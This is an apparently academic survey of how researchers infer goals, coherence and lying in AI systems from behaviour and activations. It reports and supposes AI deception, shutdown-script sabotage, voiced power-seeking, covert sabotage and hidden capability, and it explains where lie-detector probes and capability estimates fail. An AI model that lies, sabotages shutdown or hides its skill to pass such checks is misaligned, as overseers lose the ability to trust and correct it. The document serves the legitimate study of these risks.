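All these methods assume something about how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation cannot supply this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function together with a planner, which is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner turns the one into the other. Even if an observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, these explanations all fit:

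- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward is.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does in each situation, and its planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and its planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each explanation fits the maze agent's choice of B when A is six steps away and its choice of A when A is three steps away. Testing the agent in other mazes would not show which explanation is right, because each one fits whatever the agent does.

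One would expect to dismiss such explanations as contrived and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits can be used to generate the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
2. Each of the contrived explanations adds only a little code to a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest that fit.
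3. An explanation that people would find reasonable has to specify the agent's biases in detail, so it is probably longer. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine, and the explanation would have to include by how much.
4. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes almost no extra code, so an agent with the opposite goal that always acts against it is about as simple as the reasonable explanation.

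The third step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. It may fail for simple artificial agents. A three-step search and two prize values could well be the shortest description of how the maze agent behaves in thousands of mazes. But the contrived explanations would be only slightly longer, and the fourth step would still apply, so simplicity would give at most a weak reason to prefer the true explanation. The argument also assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a reward take little code, as they do in most ordinary languages.

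### Does measuring the budget break the tie?

Developers can measure how much computation an AI system uses, which may seem to solve this problem. Suppose the maze agent's records show that it examined only positions within three steps of where it stood. Then it cannot have compared A with B, so taking B is not evidence that it prefers B. The measurement rules out interpreting B as an ideal planner's choice, without assuming anything about the agent's goals.

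However, measuring the agent's budget doesn't rule out the contrived explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the related idea of counting running time as part of an explanation's complexity, and find that it doesn't help, because a planner that ignores the reward takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself. The reversed explanation also fits the budget, since searching three steps ahead for the worst prize takes as much work as searching for the best.

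Measuring an agent's computational budget therefore helps distinguish only between planners that use their computation to get what they want. We still have to assume that the agent is one of these. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, and suggest that people must share many such assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Assuming that an agent pursues its goals as well as its budget allows is much weaker than assuming that it pursues them perfectly, and may be reasonable for a system trained to succeed at tasks. Even then, the system's goal may not be the one its developers intended.

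In practice, it is also hard to infer planning depth from total computation. An agent that learned the way to A during training could go there without any search, while another could spend a lot of computation on something irrelevant. Running time sets an upper limit on how much an agent searched during a choice, but to find out how far ahead it looked, we need to know what the computation was for.

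An agent's behaviour also leaves its beliefs uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what an AI system might do in a new situation, given all the models of the world compatible with its past actions. An observer may be able to narrow down the system's possible actions without identifying a single set of beliefs.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

A less ambitious aim is to measure whether a system pursues goals at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on Dennett's view that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision and a given utility function, it is

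MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log P_β(action) − log(1 / number of options)]

Here P_β is the probability the Boltzmann model assigns to the action the system takes, and the logarithms are natural. The measure is how much better the model predicts that action than random guessing does.

In one example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Guessing its move at random scores log(1/2), or −0.69. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best Boltzmann prediction gives this an 80% probability and scores −0.50, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always gets the cheese, the best prediction is perfect and MEG is 0.69. MEG is 0 for a system that acts at random or cannot affect the outcome.

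MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without going over a cliff. The score fell towards 0 as they made the agent act more randomly. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is trying.

The measure uses the Boltzmann model, so it also ignores how difficult a decision is. It also allows negative values of β, which describe a system that tends to choose the worse option. Suppose the maze agent always takes B, and an observer tests the hypothesis that it values A at 8 and B at 5. A strongly negative β predicts this choice perfectly, so the agent gets the maximum score of 0.69, the same as an agent that always takes A. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that gives a negative score to systems that do worse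 than chance, but under it, a short-sighted planner that wants A but always takes B would seem to be avoiding A.

The forum post *Goal-directedness* raises the same problem with a wasp that drowns in a trap of sugar water. Assuming that the wasp wanted to be in the trap predicts its behaviour better than assuming that it wanted sugar. Likewise, a weak chess player who usually loses might seem to be trying to lose. The post proposes judging explanations that combine a goal with constraints, such as a limit on the number of positions a player can examine per move. Adding constraints makes an explanation more complicated, so it has to predict behaviour better to be worth accepting.

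MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so a language model's score with respect to the text it outputs would not be very informative. A low score may only mean that the observer did not think of the right goal.

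### Evidence from how a system thinks

These difficulties are a reason to examine how a system reaches its decisions. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, argues that neither expected utility theory nor Dennett's intentional stance is enough to explain what it would mean for an advanced AI system to have goals. The intentional stance works for people and familiar machines because observers already know roughly what goals they are likely to have, but we cannot assume the same for a neural network with a trillion parameters. Ngo argues that a theory of agency has to determine whether human ideas about goals apply to such a system, so it cannot begin by assuming that they do.

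Ngo instead proposes judging agency by six cognitive abilities: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing actions for their outcomes), scale, coherence and flexibility. On this approach, a system that can't plan a route to A may still have some of the other abilities, so failing to reach A doesn't show that it has no goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which an agent's reasoning reveals a goal that can't be identified from a single action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one pair of cards in Bob's hand would beat it, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they will compare hands. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Someone who could read her algorithm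 would see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when she was likely to win or to lose.

Reading an algorithm helps only if the observer knows what its parts represent. In Alice's case, the observer needs to be sure that a variable called "probability of winning" tracks that probability. The parts of a neural network have no such labels. MacDermott and colleagues expected that studying a network's mechanisms could show which outcomes it is aiming at, more reliably in new situations than a behavioural measure could. In 2024, however, they thought this research was too immature to replace behavioural measures.

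For the maze agent, an observer would look for an internal quantity that represents each prize's value and for signs of where the search stopped. A high number attached to A could equally represent danger, so the observer would have to change the number and see whether the agent became more or less likely to go to A when A was within its reach.

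## Do language models fail from wrong goals or from incoherence?

An observer can work out whether an agent in a maze could have reached a prize. It is harder to work out whether a language model could have completed a task, because one task may require arithmetic, planning and checking, and the model may be good at some of these and bad at others. A model that fails may lack the ability, be aiming at something else, or have no stable aim and so do different things on different attempts. Since 2025, researchers have designed experiments to distinguish these explanations.

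### How much of its ability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Earlier measures often gave a low score to a system that tried hard but lacked the skill. Everitt and colleagues instead compare a model with what it could have achieved:

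GD = (actual score − random score) / (score predicted from the model's skills − random score)

A model scores 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it does as well as its skills allow, even if it still does the task badly.

The tasks take place in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%. A single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically wrong by about 0.8 cm, and the average of sixteen measurements by about 0.2 cm. The researchers tested how well a model can measure by separately asking it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the tower task.

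With four blocks, for example, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

In other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and to build them while the program randomly changed some of their actions and added irrelevant text. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so.

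The models fell short most clearly in gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building without doing so.

More capable models were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building the towers it was told to build, but no better than the other models when it also had to choose which towers to build, so it got a lower goal-directedness score. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did that larger task imperfectly, but about as well as their skills predicted. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting property of each model.

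A low score does not show why a model did not use its full ability. Developers may have trained it to keep its outputs short, in which case it is trading accuracy against another goal and should work harder for a higher reward. The closest test of this was telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", which improved its towers but left them far below what its skills predicted.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

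Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that more intelligent agents might behave less coherently, and described humans as a "hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour. If this is also true of AI systems, their failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea by giving models the same question many times. They divide a model's error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes between runs:

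error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

On a coding task with a single test, passing can be scored as 1 and failing as 0. If a model passes three runs out of four, its error, the average squared distance from 1, is 0.25. Its average score is 0.75, so its bias is 0.25 and its squared bias is 0.0625. The remaining 0.1875 of the error is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.1875/0.25, or 0.75. A model that fails every run has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.

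Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on scientific and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median had more incoherent errors but about the same accuracy.

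The difference between long and short runs does not show that reasoning for longer causes incoherence. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The questions themselves could also explain the difference. If only one or two answers to a question have a short argument in their favour, but several have a long one, longer runs will produce more varied answers whichever model is used.

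The results on model size were mixed. In Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and rose with size on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. In another experiment, small models learned to imitate a procedure for minimising a mathematical function, and bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. In a survey reported in the paper, people judged more intelligent animals, machines and organisations to be less coherent, but this is evidence only of their impressions. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the link between intelligence and error-incoherence an "inconsistent relationship".

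### Whether variance shows the absence of a goal

In the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM points out that bias can come from a lack of ability. The smallest models in the imitation experiment were consistently wrong because they could not follow the procedure, which doesn't suggest that they had a different goal. High error-incoherence also doesn't show that a model has no goal. A very capable model could have a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error would be variance, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it would fail to pursue goals of its own coherently.

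Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, apologised for the original blog post, parts of which were "sloppy", but defended the paper. Sohl-Dickstein thinks a model with so little bias would be safer, because any goal it was not trained to pursue would probably differ between runs. A deceptive model would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended, so its errors would appear as bias.

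That reply assumes that a deceptive model fails in the same way every time. Suppose a model sabotages only one run in ten of the coding task, to avoid suspicion, and passes the rest. Its error-incoherence is 0.9, the same as that of a model that fails one run in ten by accident. The measure can also mislead in the other direction. A model that stops after four divisions and always calls 1591 prime has an error-incoherence of 0, although its only goal may be to give the right answer.

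Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found another problem by running made-up answers through the original code. A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly in eight runs out of nine gets the maximum incoherence score of 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer in eight runs and the right one in the other gets 0.125. When the most common answer is correct, the formula finds almost no bias and counts nearly all of the error as variance. A model can therefore seem more incoherent as it becomes more accurate, even if its answers change less often.

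Graham and colleagues also applied four other measures, such as how often two runs give different answers, to three families of open models. On the hardest general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. This is a strong reason to doubt that larger models are less coherent. The finding about longer reasoning is less affected, because models are less accurate on the questions that take them longest, and lower accuracy would tend to reduce their error-incoherence.

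Inconsistent failures may also have several causes. The forum post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) distinguishes models that lose track of something they read earlier, models that never look for the information they need, and models with badly calibrated values. It proposes testing a model by repeating the crucial information just before the decision, or by giving the model a way to ask for more. If the failure disappears, the model's values were probably not the cause. These tests resemble showing a maze agent the route to the better prize, but the post reports no results from them.

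### Irrationality as a gap in utility

Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, argue that a model may have acquired the right values in training and still fail to act on them. They call the size of this failure rational value risk:

rational value risk = average utility of rational answers − average utility of the model's answers

In the formal definition, the rational answers come from the best possible setting of the model's parameters. This resembles Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal program. Nobody knows how to find the best setting, so the experiments use a substitute. For mathematics and coding, a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0, and Qian and He assume that a rational reasoner always gets 1. The rational value risk is then the model's error rate.

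The open model Qwen2.5-72B had a rational value risk of 0.042 on school mathematics problems and 0.885 on recent competition problems, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.431. Qwen2.5-72B's risk was probably higher on the competition problems because most of them are too hard for it, not because it is 21 times less rational when solving them. Despite its formal definition, the measure as used here treats inability as irrationality, as an ideal-rationality definition does.

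Conversations have no single correct answer, so Qian and He use the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the rational standard. The results depend on which model judges the answers. On one set of conversations, Qwen2.5-72B had a risk of −0.002 when it judged the answers itself and 0.079 when another DeepSeek model judged them.

Some results show what a model could have achieved. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each problem in a mathematics test several times and submitted its most common answer, its risk fell from 0.451 with two attempts to 0.212 with 32. The model could therefore have avoided more than half of its two-attempt errors with more computation and no further training, but it may have been unable to avoid the rest.

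Qian and He also followed an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, through its training. On the school problems, its risk fell from 0.412 after training on example answers to 0.142 after training on preferences between answers, and then to 0.139 after training on problems with checkable answers. They conclude that aligning a model's values reduces irrationality without removing it. But the same training may also have made the model better at mathematics, and we can't tell the two effects apart from the error rate.

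### Actions compared with a decoded map

A model may also make a bad move because it is mistaken about its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to allow for this by reading a model's beliefs from its activations. The open model GPT-OSS-20B received the whole of each grid as text and had to reach a goal square. The grids varied in size and number of walls. On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal in the smallest grids, 7 squares wide, and 78.7% in the largest, 15 squares wide.

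Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the model's activations what each square of the grid contained, and combined its predictions into a map. The probe was right about roughly 70% of squares. It usually placed the goal close to its true position but often missed walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on this map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been optimal if the map had been correct. The researchers conclude that inaccurate beliefs, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, account for a substantial share of the failures.

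One reason for caution is that the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, at about 87% against 82.5%, which is surprising if the map shows what the model believed. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model's beliefs about positions are imprecise, and that the map leaves this out because it has only one square for the goal and one for the agent. Allowing several candidate squares raised the fit above that of the real grid, but it can make more moves count as optimal. Some mistakes will also count as optimal on an inaccurate map by chance, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal in an open grid. Altering activations at single layers did not change the model's moves, so it is unclear whether the decoded information guides its behaviour.

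Another experiment found something more like a competing goal. Arghal and colleagues put a key in grids that had no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. They suggest that the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Telling the model that the key opens nothing would help show whether it is mistaken about the key's use or would pursue keys regardless.

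### Models that contradict their stated aims

Some researchers study misalignment by fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden security flaws. The resulting models often express harmful aims on unrelated subjects. Graham and colleagues asked whether such models are consistent enough to be described as having any aims.

Varied answers alone would not show that a model is incoherent, because a coherent agent may also vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference. Ambiguity can also make a model appear to have a goal. In an experiment that Graham and colleagues cite, reasoning models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work. The sabotage looked like self-preservation, but it largely disappeared when other researchers made clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took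 priority over the work.

Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, unambiguous questions with either high stakes or a clearly desirable answer. They put each question to each model 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into groups so that no single agent could sincerely give answers from two different groups. The score is the entropy of the answers across these groups, measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. It is 0 if all the answers are compatible and about 0.69 if they divide evenly between two groups.

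Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code scored 0.89, equivalent to splitting evenly among about 2.4 positions. When the researchers asked whether it had goals its developers had not intended, it said in one run that it wanted "maximum power and influence" and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place. Another version, trained on details that match Hitler's biography, often answered "Who are you?" as if it were Hitler. But it was just as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?", so it had not simply adopted his identity.

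Fine-tuning on insecure code also reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy on school mathematics from 94% to 78%, so lost ability may explain some of its contradictions. It cannot explain all of them, because the Hitler version had no such loss and was still less consistent than ordinary models. Mixing in ordinary training data restored consistency in two models fine-tuned on politically slanted answers about economics.

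Given these results, a single statement by a fine-tuned model is poor evidence that it has the goal it describes. The model may still have a goal, because what it writes about its aims may differ from what guides its actions. A low score doesn't show that a model is safe, since a model with a stable harmful goal could give compatible answers every time.

### Two models with identical answers

We can compare what these measures assume by returning to the 46 numbers between 1500 and 1700 that are not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, of which 27 are prime. Two models are asked whether each number is prime. One has time for only those four divisions, so its best guess is always "prime". The other can identify every prime, but always answers "prime" because its goal is to make the user believe that every number is prime. Both models get the same 27 right and the same 19 wrong in every run.

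| Measure | Model that cannot tell | Model that hides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness, given ability | 1 | 0.17 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0 |
| Rational value risk | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Self-contradiction | 0 | 0 |

Only the first measure distinguishes the two models, because only it includes an estimate of what each could have done. Random guessing would get half the answers right. The limited model could get at most 27/46, or 0.587, and it does, so it scores 1. The other model also gets 0.587 but could have got every answer right, so it scores (0.587 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.17.

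The other measures need a similar estimate before they can support a conclusion about goals. Consistent errors suggest a wrong goal only if the model could have avoided them. Arghal and colleagues' comparison also depends on a model's limits, because it checks each move against an ideal planner's move on the decoded map. A model that had the right goal and an accurate map, but planned badly, would seem less goal-directed than it was.

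Estimating ability from behaviour can fail when a model hides its skill. Everitt and colleagues assume that a model will show its full skill in short subtasks because these require less goal-directedness than long tasks. But a model that can do more than four divisions could also stop after four in the separate test of finding factors. The testers would then conclude that four was its limit, and it would score 1, just like the model that really has that limit.

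## When is a false statement by a limited system a lie?

A model that answers "prime" for every number may have time for at most four divisions, or it may be hiding what it can do. Its false answers could be lies only in the second case. Researchers who want to count lies therefore need to decide what counts as evidence of a lie, and they disagree about whether the model's beliefs matter. Some avoid the question. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) discusses 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition of deception.

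### Definitions with and without beliefs

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adapts the traditional definition of lying for language models. A model lies if it makes a statement that differs from its belief and intends the receiver to believe that statement. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) drops the requirement of intent and defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false.

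Two surveys, both called *AI Deception*, define deception mainly by its effects. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define it as systematically causing false beliefs in others while pursuing some outcome other than the truth. One of their examples is CICERO, Meta's program for playing the strategy game Diplomacy. After ten minutes offline, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. We can see that such falsehoods could help CICERO win without settling whether it had beliefs. Park and colleagues think there are good arguments that some AI systems have beliefs and goals, but they think society should respond to the risk either way.

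In the later survey, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) count a signal as deceptive if it meets three conditions. The receiver's action must actually or potentially benefit the system. The action must be reasonable given what the receiver now believes, allowing for limited rationality. And the receiver's belief must differ from the system's own. Because of the third condition, an evaluator still has to find out what the system believes, and a true statement can be deceptive. For example, a model that mistakes a prime number for a composite one, and benefits from persuading a user that the number is prime, meets all three conditions.

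Defining deception by its effects can give odd results for limited systems. Suppose developers reward a model for users' approval, and users like confident answers. When users ask whether a number is prime, the model has time for only four divisions. It always answers "prime", which leaves many users with false beliefs. This looks like deception under Park and colleagues' definition, although the model could not have found the right answers. The verdict is defensible, since the model could have admitted it was unsure. But if the developers had rewarded accuracy instead, the same answers from a model with the same limits would count as errors.

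### How tests check what a model believes

Recent tests establish a model's belief separately and then look for statements that contradict it. MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a fact with a known answer. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no questions they add two indirect ones. Another language model then identifies the answer each response commits to. If the neutral answers agree but contradict the answer given under pressure, the model has lied. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model has no belief about the fact and so cannot have lied. Evasive answers do not count as lies either.

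Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result on 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier answers had been lies, and its replies matched the test's verdicts 83.6% of the time. The researchers wrote scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, rather than checking for intention.

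Models trained with more computation were more accurate on MASK but tended to lie more often. The method may account for part of this increase in lying, because larger models were more likely to give consistent answers to neutral prompts and so had more beliefs to contradict.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, infer what a model knows from its accuracy when it has no reason to lie:

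P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth, given a prompt that tells or tempts the model to lie)

A model that normally answers 95% of questions correctly, but only 10% when prompted to lie, has a hallucination rate of 5% and a lying rate of 90%. The 90% includes questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so it measures lying only if the questions are limited to those the model can answer.

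Huan and colleagues chose questions that Llama-3.1-8B nearly always answered correctly by default and falsely when told to lie. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words, reduced false answers to about the normal error rate. This is good evidence that the model still had the right answers while it was giving wrong ones, because removing components is unlikely to have supplied them. Another method, adding a fixed adjustment to the model's activations, raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%. However, many of the prompts openly asked for a lie, for example about the capital of Australia. A false reply to such a request misleads nobody, so it is not a lie under the traditional definition.

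A model that plays a character raises a similar problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define lying relative to the "default belief", the answer the ordinary assistant consistently gives when it has no incentive to lie. They sample five answers to each question and discard questions the assistant gets wrong. Under this definition, a model instructed to play a flat-earther lies whenever it says the earth is flat, although an actor saying the same line would not be lying. The researchers chose this definition for safety reasons, because users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for it.

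All these checks treat a belief as what the model would answer without pressure. This works well for facts the model can recall at once, but when it has to work out the answer, the result depends on how long it can reason during the check. Suppose a model helping to sell a list of primes has time for four divisions before it calls 1591 prime. If the neutral questions allow twelve divisions, it will answer "not prime" each time, and the test will record a lie even though the model had not found the factors when it made the claim. The neutral questions therefore need the same inference budget as the statement under test. Even then, a model under pressure may use that budget to persuade the customer instead of dividing, so the evaluator also needs to know how the model used it.

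### Where lie detectors fail

A lie detector uses a model's activations, output probabilities or written reasoning to predict whether the model is lying. To test one, researchers need examples of models known to believe the opposite of what they state. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

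They therefore trained 13 models of their own. One type acts on a hidden belief that the user is female. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it uses feminine forms and mentions the user's gender in its written reasoning, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. In situations unlike those in training, models of this type acted on the belief in 60% of cases when trained from one base model and 78% when trained from a newer one.

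Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on these models and on models that had only been prompted to lie. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest statements identified as honest. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
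| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning did better on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. But this detector had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They acknowledge that the problem is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so a test of this kind can include only lies that some method can find.

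Von Klinski and colleagues studied why probes fail. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given in the role of a character who rejects basic facts. They measured how often a probe rates a random true answer as more honest than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.901 when the true answers followed an ordinary prompt and the false ones followed the character prompt. When both followed the character prompt, it scored 0.328, worse than guessing.

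One cause is that probes confuse honesty with obedience. In another test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the bracket instruction, while a wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the existing probes usually scored the obedient wrong answers as more honest, and the exception had ranked true and false answers backwards in the main test. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to answer wrongly, and it scored 0.976 with the shared character prompt. They expect other confusions to remain. On a newer model, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all their tests for specific confusions but scored only 0.171 with the shared prompt.

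These probes were mostly trained on simple facts, such as which country a city is in. It is unclear what they would output for a model that has done four of twelve divisions and has a guess but no answer.

### A definition tied to the work done

A resource-bounded definition can keep the traditional conditions and tie belief to the computation behind the statement. A system lies to a listener by asserting S if both of these hold:

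1. When it asserted S, the computation it had already done had brought its credence in S below one half, and it could retrieve that result within a small stated budget.
2. It asserted S in order to make the listener believe S.

With the small budget, the system can look up a result but not work out a new one. Evaluators could test the second condition by changing the listener or the incentive and checking whether the system still makes the statement when it has nothing to gain from being believed. Unlike Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty, this definition depends on what the system had already concluded, so a model that calls 1591 prime can be lying after twelve divisions but not after four.

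On this definition, a system does not lie when it gives a wrong answer that it would have corrected with another minute of computation. If the definition counted everything the system could have computed in that minute as part of what it believed, almost every avoidable mistake would be a lie, because a system that answers a question normally intends the listener to believe the answer.

Failing to check a statement may be a fault even if the statement is not a lie. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that contemporary systems should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. People can apply this standard without establishing what the system believed, but they have to decide how much checking is reasonable.

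Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, offers a way to price the checking. The proposal concerns what a company knows when it relies on AI to search its records, and scores each procedure for establishing a fact:

score = (1 − error rate) / (1 + T/τ)

Here T is the expected time the procedure takes and τ is a reference time. The company knows the fact if its best procedure scores above a threshold, which depends on the stakes. If τ is one minute and the error rate is 2%, a one-second search scores 0.96, a one-minute search 0.49 and an hour's search 0.02. The same formula could measure how avoidable a model's mistake was. But the formula lets speed make up for unreliability. An instant coin toss on a yes-or-no question scores 0.50, slightly more than the one-minute search, so separate limits on time and error would be safer.

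Computational limits do little to excuse a system that falsely claims to have checked something. Suppose a model divides 1597 by 2, 3, 5 and 7, then reports that it has checked the number and found it to be prime. Its answer is correct, but it is a guess, because confirming it by division takes twelve steps. The model needs no further arithmetic to know that it stopped early. If it knew this and wanted the user to think otherwise, it lied about its work.

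The system does need a record of what it did. If the divisions appear in its written reasoning or in a program's log, it can look them up. It may not be able to look up steps that took place only in its activations. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, which is often used in these experiments, is unreliable at introspection. So a false report about internal steps may be a mistake, but a false report about running a program is much harder to excuse.

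**A true statement that the listener cannot work through** can be deceptive, though it is not a lie. Suppose a manager asks a model whether a supplier may raise its prices. The model has worked out that the contract allows any increase, but replies that prices are fixed "except as provided in clause 41 and schedule 9". A reader with unlimited time would see what the exception allows, but a busy manager will conclude that prices are fixed. Starace and colleagues cite research in which language models misled through phrasing that was literally accurate. MASK leaves out such cases because it tests only for explicit falsehoods.

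A definition of deception must therefore account for the listener's limits as well as the speaker's. The model deceives the manager if it chose its wording because of what someone with little time would conclude. Experts often make true statements that others cannot follow, so difficulty alone does not prove deception. Chen, Fang and colleagues suggest three signs that a misleading signal is strategic: the system sends the signal more often when it gains more from doing so, sends it reliably in similar situations, and changes what receivers believe and do by sending it. An evaluator could look for all three by varying what the model gains if the manager misunderstands.

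### Systems that avoid finding out

The fourth case raises the most serious objection to the definition. A model that sells lists of primes might stop testing 1591 after four divisions because further work could spoil the sale. It has not concluded that 1591 is composite, so by this definition it does not lie when it calls the number prime. Basing the definition on work done therefore seems to give models a reason to avoid checking.

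Training could make this worse. Evans and colleagues warn that if falsehoods are profitable and developers check only for honesty, a system has an incentive to believe the falsehoods, which they call "strategic delusion". They prefer to require truthfulness, which evaluators can assess without examining the system's beliefs. Under that requirement, believing a falsehood no longer excuses stating it, but the requirement alone does not distinguish a model that avoided the answer from one that could not have found it.

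The main reply is that chosen ignorance is a different fault from lying and needs its own category. The law already has several such categories. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes recklessness as consciously taking an unreasonable risk, and negligence as creating a risk that one may not have noticed but should have. According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), some legal systems also recognise conscious negligence, in which a person foresees a harm but believes it will not happen.

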